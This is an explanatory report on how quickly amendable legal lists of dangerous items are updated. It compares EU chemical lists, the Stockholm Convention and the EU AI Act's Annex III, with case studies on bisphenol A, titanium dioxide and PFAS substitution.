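# How quickly can legal lists of dangerous AI capabilities be updated?

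## What an amendable list is and how its speed can be measured

An amendable annex is a list at the back of a law or treaty that officials or member states can change through a simpler procedure than amending the law itself requires. A formal decision to add an item is called a listing. Governments have long used such lists for drugs, endangered species and toxic chemicals. AI legislators have adopted the same approach, in which the law sets out the duties once and the list of dangerous uses or capabilities is supposed to be updated as the technology changes. Chemical regulators have about twenty years of experience with two large examples, the Stockholm Convention (a global treaty on long-lived toxic chemicals, in force since 2004) and REACH (the EU's main chemicals regulation, in force since 2007). AI regulators have almost none, so the chemical record is a natural source of evidence on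 how such lists work in practice.

### Why the duties and the list are separate

The main text of a law sets out who must do what, and the annex lists the things those duties apply to. The Stockholm Convention, for instance, requires its member states to eliminate the chemicals listed in its Annex A. The EU AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk AI systems, and its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring and detecting cheating in exams.

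The split is partly for tidiness. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for people who draft EU laws, recommends an annex for material that is bulky or technical, such as product lists, tables of figures and sampling methods. More importantly, it bars an annex from creating any right or obligation that the main text lacks. Legislators can therefore let someone else amend the list without giving them the power to create new duties.

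When a company's product enters the list, the company takes on every duty in the main text, even though the main text hasn't changed. For that company, the listing has much the same effect as a new law, which helps explain why legislators and governments usually keep some right to object.

The other reason is speed. In Recital 173 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the EU's legislators explain that the Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the high-risk list so that the framework can adapt where necessary. Legal scholars call law's tendency to fall behind technology the pacing problem. In *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024) regard flexible provisions as unavoidable in a field that moves this quickly, but they also point out that if officials can change the list easily, companies and citizens find it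 harder to predict what the law will require of them.

### Three ways to change a list

A legislature can change any part of a law by passing a new one, and this is the only way to change a list when the law gives nobody else the power to edit it. The AI Act gives the Commission no power to edit its list of banned practices, which is in Article 5 of the main text. The European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) therefore had to pass a full amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), when they decided in July 2026 to ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The same law added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

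A lighter route is a delegated or technical decision, in which the legislature authorises an executive body or agency to edit the list. The EU's main version is the delegated act, a binding measure by which the Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. According to EUR-Lex's official explainer, *Delegated acts*, the EU typically uses these acts to adapt laws and their annexes to technical and scientific progress. The law must first define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The Commission then consults experts from the member states and adopts the act. Either Parliament or the Council can block the act within a set period, usually two months, and either can also revoke the power altogether. Under Article 290 of the EU's governing treaty, in the consolidated text of the European Union (2016), a veto requires more than half of all members of Parliament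 or a qualified majority in the Council.

The AI Act allows more time for second thoughts. Under its Article 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can add another three. An addition to Annex III that the Commission has already adopted may thus wait half a year before it enters into force. (Delegated acts are easy to confuse with implementing acts, which the Commission also adopts. As the Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts* explains, implementing acts cannot modify the main law, so they are no use for changing an annex that forms part of it.)

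Treaties have no executive with comparable powers, so the parties must vote to change a list. The Stockholm Convention's *Amendments* page shows that an annex is much simpler to amend than the body of the treaty. To change the body, a party must submit its proposal in time for the secretariat to circulate it six months before a meeting. The parties then adopt it by consensus or, as a last resort, by a vote of three fourths of those present and voting. Three fourths of all parties must then ratify the change before it enters into force, and it binds only those that accepted it.

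Adding a chemical to the list takes the same notice and the same vote, but no general round of ratification. The listing binds each party after a year unless that party declares before then that it cannot accept it. However, some parties declared under Article 25 of the Convention that no new listing binds them until they ratify it. One listing can therefore take effect on different dates in different countries, or never take effect in some, which matters for any measurement of speed.

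A committee of experts reviews each chemical before the vote. According to *2023 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions*, a briefing from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the experts are meant to address whether and how the treaty can control a substance, and the governments are meant to decide whether it should.

### Recognition, procedural and effect lag

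How long does a listing take? The answer depends on where one starts and stops the clock. The economist Milton Friedman faced a similar problem in 1948, when explaining why government efforts to steady an economy can arrive after a slump is already over. Friedman split the delay into the time before anyone recognises the need to act, the time from recognition to action, and the time from action to effect. The same split works for lists, with the boundaries at events that leave a paper trail:

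- Recognition lag is the time from the first serious evidence of danger to a formal proposal to list.
- Procedural lag is the time from the formal proposal to the listing decision.
- Effect lag is the time from the listing decision to the day the resulting duties bind.

An invented example shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose manufacturers use a flame retardant, Substance K, in furniture foam, and it has the following history.

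| Date | Event | Lag that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | A university team finds Substance K in human blood and liver damage in exposed rats | None (the clock starts) |
| March 2015 | A government formally proposes a listing | Recognition lag: 11 years |
| September 2017 | Treaty parties vote to list it | Procedural lag: 2 years 6 months |
| March 2021 | The duty to stop production binds | Effect lag: 3 years 6 months |

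The treaty's secretariat could truthfully report that it handled Substance K in two and a half years, which sounds fast for a global agreement. A doctor who read the 2004 study would count 17 years. A foam manufacturer that only started paying attention at the vote had three and a half years to find a replacement, and might find that too short. If the parties also granted a specific exemption (permission to continue one use, usually for a limited time) for aircraft seats until March 2026, some production would still be legal 22 years after the first warning.

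The example also shows why the choice of lag matters for reform. Halving the procedural lag would save 15 months out of 17 years, or about 7%. To get Substance K off the market sooner, it would be more useful to find out why no government proposed listing it for 11 years.

Recognition lag is the most disputable of the three numbers because people can disagree about which evidence was serious. Suppose a second laboratory confirmed the rat study in March 2010. Counting from then shortens the recognition lag from eleven years to five. Procedural lag has clear start and end dates, but averages of it can make a list look faster than it is because they usually cover only the items that were added. A substance that has waited ten years for a decision is left out of the average until the decision comes, and a substance that nobody has proposed has no procedural lag.

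Effect lag is partly deliberate. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* tells drafters to separate the date an act enters into force from the date it applies, wherever people need time to meet their obligations. Legislators can also lengthen the lag later, as the European Union did in the July 2026 law, which moved the start of the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

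Friedman also observed that a rule that responds automatically has no recognition lag. Some AI laws contain such a rule in the form of a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple comparison between a measured quantity and a set value, with more scrutiny for whoever exceeds that value. The EU AI Act, for example, has a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations used to train a model). A new model that exceeds this number falls under the rule without anyone having to propose adding it. But the number can go out of date, and changing it is subject to all three lags.

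### Hazard and risk

A list's evidence threshold is what a proposer must show, and how firmly. It depends heavily on whether the list is about hazard or risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, gives the standard engineering definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and a risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on exposure, meaning how many people come into contact with the hazard, how much of it, and for how long.

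The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC (2025), classifies agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, without estimating the size of the risk. It places both tobacco and processed meat in Group 1, its category for agents that cause cancer in humans, because the evidence for each is convincing. But long-term smoking is far more likely to give a person cancer than long-term consumption of processed meat.

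A list's rules may require evidence of hazard, evidence of risk, or each at a different stage. In the Stockholm procedure, as IISD describes it, the experts first check whether a chemical persists, builds up in living things, travels far and has adverse effects, which is mostly a test of hazard. They then assess whether the chemical is likely to cause significant harm through its spread in the environment, which is closer to a test of risk.

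Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the AI Act defines risk as engineers do, by probability and severity. Under Article 7 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission may add a use to Annex III only if it is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The criteria include how widely people use the system, what harm it has already caused, how many people it could affect and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. The Commission need not wait for proven injuries, since likely use and documented allegations also count. Still, much of this evidence is easier to gather once a system is in wide use.

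A capability threshold, by contrast, is a hazard test. It is triggered by what a model can do, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, whether or not anyone has asked it to. A compute threshold is a proxy for hazard and measures neither hazard nor risk directly. AI hazards are also harder to pin down than chemical ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the example of goal misspecification, in which developers train a system towards an objective that differs from what they want. Safety researchers generally accept this as a hazard, but the paper asks whether it is one in every system or only in one that is also superintelligent and scheming.

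A hazard-based list can in principle have a short recognition lag, because a laboratory can often demonstrate a hazard before a product reaches many people, but it will also catch things that hardly anyone is exposed to. Ebers, whose paper had support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, objects to the AI Act's categories on roughly this ground and wants them to rest on more empirical evidence. Yet Ebers accepts that nobody can reliably assess the risks of a new AI system in advance, and concludes that regulators must be able to correct their classifications later. That approach depends a good deal on how well the amendment procedure works.

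### Two errors

A list can omit something dangerous or include something that is not. Given the same evidence, a stricter evidence threshold for listing makes wrong inclusions rarer and wrong omissions more common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI version of this trade-off as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

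Omissions usually hurt the people exposed, who may be numerous, scattered and unaware of their exposure, while unnecessary listings hurt producers, who know what the duties cost them and have strong reason to attend the hearing. Organised pressure against listing is therefore likely to exceed pressure for it, although campaign groups and makers of substitutes can push the other way.

The harm done by an unnecessary listing depends on the duty it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about compute and cost thresholds. If crossing one only obliges a developer to register a system with the government, wrongly including a system does little harm. If the rule restricts how developers may deploy a model, the paper calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt over time. A low standard of evidence is therefore much easier to defend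 for a list that triggers paperwork than for one that triggers a ban.

Removal matters too, since a mistaken listing does less harm if regulators can undo it. Article 7 of the AI Act (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the Commission delete a use from Annex III only if the use no longer poses significant risks and the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection. An official who doubts that the second condition can be met has a reason to leave the use on the list.

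Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of a list. A regulator could cut the procedural lag to zero by listing everything on suspicion, but most of the entries would be wrong. The chemical cases can show how long each of the three lags lasted for real substances, what evidence and whose objections lengthened them, and whether putting the list in an annex shortened the lag that did the most harm. Those answers bear directly on whether the same design can keep an AI list up to date.

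## The REACH Candidate List and the case of bisphenol A

REACH has two lists of hazardous chemicals. A chemical normally goes first on the Candidate List, where the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) names substances of very high concern (SVHCs). The Commission may later add it to Annex XIV, the authorisation list. Once an Annex XIV entry takes full effect, a company needs the Commission's permission to keep using the substance.

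Comparing the Candidate List with Annex XIV is a good way to test what slows a list down, because the chemicals and their hazards are the same on both but the consequences of listing are very different. The Candidate List mainly requires companies to pass on information, and a substance usually joins it within four or five months of a formal proposal. Listing on Annex XIV is close to a ban. Some substances have taken more than nine years to move there from the Candidate List, and most are still not on it.

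### How a substance gets onto the Candidate List

Under Article 59 of REACH, *Identification of substances referred to in Article 57* (2016), the process starts only when a member state prepares a dossier on a substance or the Commission asks ECHA to prepare one. A toxicologist or campaign group with worrying evidence has to persuade a member state or the Commission to act, and there is no deadline for that. REACH therefore limits the procedural lag but not the recognition lag.

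The dossier has to show that the substance meets at least one of the grounds in Article 57 of REACH, whose formal title is *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The grounds are:

- The substance causes cancer, damages genes or harms reproduction (points a to c).
- It is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, meaning that it lasts in the environment, builds up in living things and poisons them (point d).
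- It is very persistent and very bioaccumulative, whether or not anyone has shown that it is toxic (point e).
- There is scientific evidence of probable serious effects that give rise to an "equivalent level of concern" (point f).

Point (f) lets regulators act on dangers that the other points do not cover. The regulation gives endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, as one example. Melamine, an ingredient of hard plastics, also qualified under point (f). *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026), a commentary by the campaign group CHEM Trust, lists melamine's persistence, mobility and toxicity among the reasons.

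None of these grounds requires evidence of exposure, so the Candidate List is a hazard list in the strict sense.

For the hazards in points (a) to (c), the dossier can be very short. The proposer may refer to an existing entry in Annex VI of the EU's classification and labelling law, a separate list that records which hazards a chemical officially has. The scientific debate has then already taken place during classification, and counting from the SVHC proposal leaves out the time it took. For example, according to ECHA's *Updated priority assessment results* (2019), Germany proposed a new classification for DOTE, a stabiliser for PVC plastic, in October 2017. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee discussed the proposal in November 2018, 13 months later, and decided to keep the existing classification.

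From there Article 59 sets a tight timetable.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| ECHA passes a government's dossier to the other member states | 30 days from receipt |
| Member states and ECHA comment | 60 days from circulation |
| ECHA refers the dossier to the Member State Committee | 15 days after comments close |
| The committee tries to reach unanimous agreement | 30 days from referral |
| If it fails, the Commission drafts a proposal | 3 months from the committee's opinion |
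| The Commission and member states take the final decision | None |

ECHA also invites comments from companies and the public. If neither the member states nor ECHA comments, ECHA must list the substance without consulting the committee. Otherwise the committee, whose members come from the national governments, must agree unanimously to the listing. The time limits add up to 135 days from the arrival of the dossier to the committee's agreement.

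Under the unanimity rule, a single objecting government can take a case off the quick route but cannot veto it. The decision then passes to the Commission and a committee of member states, where a qualified majority is enough.

Referral to the Commission can take years, however. In December 2014 the Member State Committee failed to agree that the hormonal effects of four phthalates (plastic softeners) were of equivalent concern for human health, and the Commission did not decide the matter until July 2017. The Commission also had to decide on trimellitic anhydride, an industrial chemical that can cause respiratory allergy. *Original text of the REACH regulation and its amendments* (2022), a list compiled by the German occupational safety institute IFA, includes that 2018 decision.

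Most cases stay on the quick route. For example, ECHA opened a 45-day public consultation on the flame retardant DBDPE on 27 June 2025 and added it to the list on 5 November, 131 days later, according to the product-testing company QIMA (2025). The three bisphenol A decisions, described below, each took about four months.

### What a listing requires, and how the list has grown

The duties begin at once, so there is almost no effect lag. They are also fairly light, and a manufacturer can keep making and selling the substance. According to the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *New chemical on the EU list of substances of very high concern* (2024), consumers who ask have the right to know whether an article contains a listed substance. Companies that supply professional customers must give them that information without being asked and must notify the article to an ECHA database.

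ECHA announces a running total with each batch. Since some updates merge or revise entries, the figures below are net changes.

| Period | Entries at the end of the period | Average net additions per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 (first batch) | 15 | n/a |
| 2009–2011 | 73 | 19 |
| 2012 | 138 | 65 |
| 2013–2017 | 174 | 7 |
| 2018–2021 | 219 | 11 |
| 2022–2025 | 251 | 8 |
| To 4 February 2026 | 253 | n/a |

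The latest total comes from Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). Additions in 2025 followed the usual pattern, with five entries in January, according to Agence Europe's *European Chemicals Agency adds five dangerous products to Candidate List of Substances*, three more by June and one in November.

The list grew unusually fast in 2012, when ECHA and the member states met a public target that the Commission had set for the end of that year. They used the same procedure they use now, which suggests that the list grows by only about eight entries a year because few substances are proposed, not because of the procedure. Each proposal requires a government or ECHA to spend staff time on a dossier.

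How much this matters depends on how many substances belong on the list. EcoMundo, a compliance consultancy, put the total at 201 in July 2019 and reported that it was expected to reach 1,500 eventually. At the pace since then, that would take more than 150 years. This estimate is rough because one entry can cover a whole family of chemicals, as AIHA's *Additions to ECHA Hazardous Chemicals List Bring Total to 250 Entries* (2025) points out. Even so, a list with a procedural lag of four months can still be far from complete.

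### From the Candidate List to Annex XIV

In the next stage, ECHA selects priority substances and recommends them to the Commission. Article 58, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Inclusion of substances in Annex XIV*, requires it to do so at least every second year. Priority normally goes to substances that are persistent and bioaccumulative, that companies use in large volumes, or that have "wide dispersive use", meaning they are used at many sites or by many people in ways that let the substance escape. The process therefore first considers exposure at this stage, after the Candidate List stage has assessed hazard.

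ECHA scores each substance on the criteria. It recommended both bisphenol A and Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant that companies use in much smaller quantities, after each scored 29 points in the 2019 round. Bisphenol A scored 7 for its inherent properties, 12 for volume and 10 for dispersive use. Dechlorane Plus reached the same total because it scored 13 for properties, owing to its extreme persistence.

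ECHA must first publish a draft recommendation and allow three months for comments, especially on uses that should be exempt. The Member State Committee gives an opinion, and ECHA sends its final recommendation to the Commission. The Commission must then adopt a regulation to change Annex XIV. National governments vote on the draft regulation in committee, and Parliament or the Council can object. By comparison, ECHA updates the Candidate List by changing a page on its website.

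Each Annex XIV entry has two dates. From the sunset date, nobody may sell or use the substance without an authorisation. The application date is at least 18 months earlier, and a company that applies by then may keep selling or using the substance after the sunset date until the Commission decides. According to Intertek's *EU REACH Annex XIV Authorisation List Updated to Contain 59 Entries* (2022), the Commission added five substances in April 2022, including tetraethyllead, a fuel additive. The amendment entered into force on 1 May 2022 and gave tetraethyllead an application date of 1 November 2023 and a sunset date of 1 May 2025, so the effect lag was three years.

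That amendment brought Annex XIV to 59 entries. The Candidate List had 223 at the time, so roughly one in four had reached Annex XIV. A few examples show that the early cases moved faster than the later ones. The sunset dates for musk xylene and HBCDD come from reachonline.eu's *List of substances subject to authorisation*.

| Substance | Candidate List | Annex XIV | Sunset date | Total from Candidate List to sunset |
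|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk xylene (a fragrance) | October 2008 | February 2011 | August 2014 | 5 years 10 months |
| HBCDD (a flame retardant) | October 2008 | February 2011 | August 2015 | 6 years 10 months |
| Tetraethyllead (a fuel additive) | December 2012 | April 2022 | May 2025 | 12 years 4 months |

These are substances that did get through, so the table flatters the procedure.

One reason this stage is so much slower is the work that each entry creates. Companies that want to keep using a substance must apply, and officials must assess every application. Under Article 58 of REACH, the number of new entries should take account of ECHA's capacity to handle applications. RPA's *ECHA's 12th recommendation for including substances in Annex XIV could be delayed* reports that, at a committee meeting in October 2024, ECHA's staff warned that they struggled with the volume when a substance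 had many uses in many industries. The consultancy expected the next recommendation to slip to late 2025. REACH calls for a recommendation at least every two years, but when ECHA recommended four more substances, APA Engineering, a compliance firm, noted that it was the first recommendation in more than two and a half years.

The Commission has a backlog too. In October 2024, the European Ombudsman criticised its slow decisions on authorisation applications. Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions* reports that the Commission denied being lenient towards applicants and blamed the delays on a large increase in their number. Whatever the Commission intends, a slow decision helps the applicant, because a company can keep using the substance while it waits.

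Objections also carry more weight when the consequences are larger. One ECHA recommendation covered eight substances, including lead. Sagentia's *ECHA finalises recommendation for 8 more substances to become subject to authorisation* warned that listing lead would cause problems for a wide range of industries, and noted that the Commission does not always adopt ECHA's recommendations. The ECHA Member State Committee asked the Commission to consider exempting uses of lead that other EU laws on electronics, vehicles and drinking water already allow and review.

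Some of the delay is deliberate and may be sensible. ECHA decided not to put forward MCCPs, a group of chlorinated oils used in metalworking, because officials were already working on a REACH restriction and a Stockholm listing. In a draft amendment to Annex XIV, the European Commission postponed two other substances while it assessed which kind of regulation would suit them best. A substance that never reaches Annex XIV may still be controlled in other ways, so the one-in-four figure is not a failure rate.

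ECHA can still select a substance quickly. Triphenyl phosphate, a flame retardant and plastic softener, joined the Candidate List in November 2024. By early 2026 ECHA had included it in a new draft recommendation, which was open for comment until 2 May, according to EcoMundo's *ECHA opens public consultation on its 13th draft recommendation* (2026). The Commission's decision and the transition period are still to come.

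The two lists differ both in who decides and in the consequences of listing, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. These differences are connected, because legislators were willing to let an agency run the Candidate List when listing had few direct consequences, but kept a vote for national governments on Annex XIV, which can close factories. The EU AI Act's Annex III has no information-only stage before it, so a new high-risk use would be subject to the strict duties directly. On this record, Annex XIV is probably the better guide to how fast Annex III will change.

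### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A, or BPA, is a raw material for polycarbonate plastic and for the epoxy resins that line many food cans. It is one of the best-documented cases of a long recognition lag. In 1936 the British researchers Dodds and Lawson reported that BPA acted like the hormone oestrogen in rats. They were looking for medicines, and manufacturers were not yet making plastic from it, so it is fairer to measure the lag from 1993, when a team at Stanford University found that BPA was leaching out of polycarbonate laboratory flasks and behaving like oestrogen in cells.

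The first batch of SVHCs, in 2008, did not include BPA. The EU classified BPA as toxic for reproduction in July 2016, and France then proposed it for the Candidate List. The recognition lag was about 23 years, counting from 1993, and the procedural lag was four months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | ECHA lists BPA as toxic for reproduction |
| July 2017 | ECHA adds hormone disruption in humans as a second ground |
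| January 2018 | ECHA adds hormone disruption in wildlife as a third ground |
| September 2018 | ECHA proposes BPA for Annex XIV |
| July and September 2019 | The EU General Court rejects challenges to the first two grounds |
| October 2019 | ECHA recommends BPA for Annex XIV |
| December 2020 | The General Court rejects the challenge to the third ground |
| December 2021 | The Court of Justice rejects the appeal on hormone disruption in humans |
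| April 2022 | The Commission adds five substances to Annex XIV, without BPA |
| March 2023 | The Court of Justice rejects the appeal on hormone disruption in wildlife |

PlasticsEurope, the European plastics manufacturers' association, challenged each of the three decisions in a separate case. In the case on reproductive toxicity, it pointed out that companies use BPA almost entirely as an intermediate, a substance that reacts to become another substance. REACH exempts intermediates from authorisation, so PlasticsEurope argued that they should not be on the list that leads to it. European Coatings' *EU Court confirms classification of bisphenol A* reports that the court rejected this argument, finding that intermediates are not automatically exempt from all of REACH and that the information duties can still apply to them.

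The wildlife case, *PlasticsEurope v European Chemicals Agency* (EU General Court, 2020), was more about evidence. It dealt with exploratory studies, which researchers design to find possible effects without following a standard test protocol. ECHA had used a weight-of-evidence approach, in which assessors judge a body of studies together even if none would be conclusive alone. PlasticsEurope argued that ECHA had made a manifest error, and lost. It called the judgment legally flawed and based on a misrepresentation of the evidence, and worried about the precedents for other plastics.

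PlasticsEurope appealed, and the Court of Justice of the EU ended the dispute on 9 March 2023 with its judgment in *PlasticsEurope v ECHA* (2023). Food Packaging Forum's *EU Court of Justice rules in favor of ECHA* describes the outcome as confirming that ECHA was justified in listing BPA for its effects on the environment. The appeal over human health had already failed on 21 December 2021. It concerned a decision ECHA made on 6 July 2017, according to the Court's judgment, so the dispute over human health lasted almost four and a half years.

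The listing stayed in force throughout the litigation. Under Article 278 of the EU's governing treaty, a court action does not suspend the measure being challenged unless the court orders it. ECHA recommended BPA for Annex XIV while two of the three grounds for listing were still before the courts. *Court win* (2021), from the environmental law charity ClientEarth, announced that BPA would stay on the list, but it had never been removed. ECHA spent time and money on the litigation, but this did not lengthen the effect lag.

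Companies have also lost challenges to the listing of other substances. Chemours, a US chemical company, challenged a listing decision of July 2019, and the General Court dismissed the case in February 2022, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment on the appeal. Silicone manufacturers including Dow and Evonik challenged the June 2018 listing of three ingredients known as D4, D5 and D6, and lost in June 2021, according to another Court of Justice judgment. Both appeals failed.

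PlasticsEurope's defeats did not bring BPA any closer to Annex XIV. The Commission did not add BPA in April 2022, when it acted on the 2019 round of recommendations. An entry would have had a limited effect anyway, because under 1% of the BPA made in or imported into the EU would have needed authorisation. ECHA's 2019 assessment put the total at more than a million tonnes a year and the amount within the scope of authorisation at between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes.

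Rules outside the Candidate List ended particular uses of BPA. A REACH restriction on BPA in thermal paper, which is used for till receipts, dates from 2016, before the first SVHC decision, and applied from January 2020. EU food law already banned polycarbonate baby bottles. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its estimate of a safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) …/… on the use of bisphenol A (BPA)* (2024) was an early draft of a general ban on BPA in food packaging, which the Commission adopted in December 2024. That ban matters far more to most consumers than the Candidate List, and it came 31 years after the Stanford finding and nearly eight years after the first SVHC decision.

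The BPA listing also didn't cover related chemicals. ECHA added one of them, bisphenol AF, in February 2026, nine years after it added BPA.

### Titanium dioxide, which industry won

Companies have won a major case over titanium dioxide, the white pigment in most paint, but it concerned a different list, Annex VI of the classification and labelling law. In 2019 the Commission added certain powder forms of titanium dioxide to Annex VI as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled, which triggered warning labels. That listing could not by itself have put titanium dioxide on the Candidate List, because Article 57 requires stronger evidence that a substance causes cancer.

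Pigment and paint companies sued, and in November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. The Risk Assessment Committee had relied on a study in which rats developed lung tumours, and much of the case concerned the committee's calculation of whether the dose had overwhelmed the rats' lungs. The court found that the committee had made a manifest error by using a particle density that ignored how the particles clump together. It also held that the law requires a classification to be based on an intrinsic property of the substance, and that this one was not. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025.

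The Commission had made this listing by delegated act, the instrument it would use to amend Annex III of the AI Act. The labelling duty was based on an assessment that the courts found defective, but it applied for nearly four years, from October 2021 until the final judgment. The BPA and titanium dioxide cases suggest that EU judges give regulators a lot of room to weigh uncertain studies, but will strike down a listing if the reasoning from a key study is faulty. Regulators therefore have to spend time on that reasoning before listing if they want their entries to survive a court challenge.

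### Is hazard too low a bar?

PlasticsEurope's cases were partly about a broader complaint that evidence of a hazard is not enough to show that anyone is in danger. BPA is a good example because nearly all of it goes to uses outside the scope of authorisation, and much of it reacts to form other substances. The association argued that listing it was disproportionate. The label itself may also do harm if a retailer learns that a product contains a substance of "very high concern" and drops the product without asking how much of the substance escapes.

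Defenders of the list can point out that REACH considers exposure and risk after hazard. The Candidate List only identifies hazards and makes companies disclose them. Regulators take volume and dispersive use into account when they choose priorities for Annex XIV, and Article 58 allows exemptions for uses whose risks other EU laws properly control. Regulators also know little about exposure until companies have to tell them which products contain the substance, which is the purpose of the notification duty. If they had to prove exposure and harm before listing a substance, the recognition lag would be even longer, and for BPA it was already more than two decades.

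This reply works for the information duties. It is weaker when people treat the Candidate List as a list of substances to eliminate, as the authorities encourage them to do. The Swedish Chemicals Agency says the aim of listing is to phase the substances out. A company can therefore lose customers because of a listing based on evidence of hazard alone, and may wait years for an assessment of its particular use.

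Campaigners have the opposite complaint, that a listing changes too little. According to CHEM Trust, EFSA found in 2026 that manufacturers may legally use 23 SVHCs in plastics that touch food. EFSA looked for substances that pose an immediate risk to people who swallow them, or that migrate into food at high rates, and concluded that only melamine's authorisation needs a review. It left the other 22 alone because a substance's hazard does not settle how much risk it poses. CHEM Trust replies that the food rules are out of date and that hazard alone is reason enough to ban every SVHC from these plastics. The Candidate List was quick to compile partly because nobody had to resolve first whether hazard alone justifies a ban.

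## The EU restriction on PFAS and the problem of substitutes

A list that names chemicals one at a time leaves similar chemicals legal. When the EU's restriction on bisphenol A (BPA) in till receipts took effect in January 2020, many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a very similar molecule. ECHA put bisphenol S on the Candidate List three years later, for the same kinds of harm. Regulators call it regrettable substitution when a company replaces a listed substance with an unlisted one that turns out to be harmful too.

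The obvious remedy is a group listing, a single entry that covers a whole family of substances. The EU is attempting a very large one for PFAS, the "forever chemicals". Five countries began collecting evidence for it in 2020, and ECHA's committees finished evaluating it in November 2026. The restriction is unlikely to bind anyone before 2029.

### How GenX replaced PFOA

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals with very stable bonds between carbon and fluorine. They repel water, grease and dirt, withstand heat, and break down extremely slowly. Companies have made them since the 1940s, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), an audit of how the EU regulates them. About 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them.

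PFOA is one of the best-known PFAS. The US company DuPont used it for decades to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) persuaded eight companies to phase it out by 2015. DuPont replaced it with HFPO-DA, usually known by the trade name GenX. GenX is a shorter molecule that leaves the body much faster, which was DuPont's main argument that it was safer.

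| Date | PFOA | GenX |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Eight companies agree to a US phase-out | |
| January 2009 | | The EPA lets DuPont manufacture it, with conditions |
| January 2013 | | DuPont reports tumours in rats to the EPA |
| June 2013 | ECHA adds it to the Candidate List | |
| October 2014 | Germany and Norway propose an EU restriction | |
| June 2017 | The Commission adopts the restriction | A newspaper reports GenX in the drinking water of Wilmington, North Carolina, downstream of the factory |
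| July 2019 | | ECHA adds it to the Candidate List |
| July 2020 | The EU ban starts to apply | |
| October 2021 | | The EPA publishes its final toxicity assessment |

By the time the EU ban on PFOA took effect, its replacement had already been on the Candidate List for a year. The Netherlands had proposed GenX under point (f), the "equivalent level of concern" clause, because it persists, moves easily through water and has probable effects on health. (This was the listing that Chemours, the company DuPont created to take over the business, challenged in court and lost.)

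The EPA's 2021 assessment of GenX, which replaced PFOA, set a safe daily dose of 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The EPA then allowed 20 nanograms for PFOA, so by those figures GenX was more toxic than the chemical it replaced. The EPA has since cut its PFOA figure to 0.03 nanograms, so GenX now looks less toxic than PFOA. But GenX lasts just as long in the environment and is harder to filter out of drinking water.

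This pattern is likely to recur whenever a list names PFAS individually. The carbon–fluorine bonds that make a PFAS useful also make it persistent, so the substitute that works best in an existing factory will often share the hazard of the original. The substitute also tends to look safer than it is, because scientists have had decades to study the old chemical and have hardly studied the new one. REACH is supposed to prevent this by keeping chemicals off the market until companies supply data on them, but the auditors found that this principle has largely not been put into practice for PFAS.

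The recognition lag therefore starts again with each substitute. According to the auditors, restricting a single PFAS in the EU takes five years on average and often ends in regrettable substitution. If officials ran ten such procedures at a time, they would need 700 years to restrict the 1,400 PFAS now in use.

### How the EU restricts a chemical

The group listing for PFAS would go into Annex XVII of REACH, the list of restrictions. Unlike the two lists described in the previous section, Annex XVII directly bans or limits the manufacture, sale or use of a substance. Each entry includes any exceptions. Companies do not apply for individual permission, and the substance does not have to be on the Candidate List first.

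A restriction requires stronger evidence than a Candidate List entry. Under REACH, there must be an unacceptable risk to health or the environment that needs action across the EU, and the decision must take account of economic and social effects, including whether alternatives exist. A national government or ECHA makes the case in a dossier, which two ECHA committees then assess. The Risk Assessment Committee (RAC) evaluates hazards, emissions and risks, and the Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC) weighs the benefits and costs.

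The Commission then drafts an amendment to Annex XVII, which goes through the same vote and scrutiny as an amendment to Annex XIV. REACH sets time limits for most of these steps, and the PFAS case has exceeded those limits by a wide margin.

| Step | Time limit in REACH | Universal PFAS restriction |
|---|---|---|
| From registering the intention to submitting the dossier | 12 months | 18 months |
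| Public comments on the dossier | 6 months | 6 months |
| RAC opinion | 9 months from publication for comment | 35 months |
| SEAC final opinion | 12 months from publication for comment | Almost 44 months |
| Commission draft | 3 months from the SEAC opinion | Expected in 2027 |
| Vote by national governments | None | Still to come |
| Scrutiny by Parliament and Council | 3 months | Still to come |

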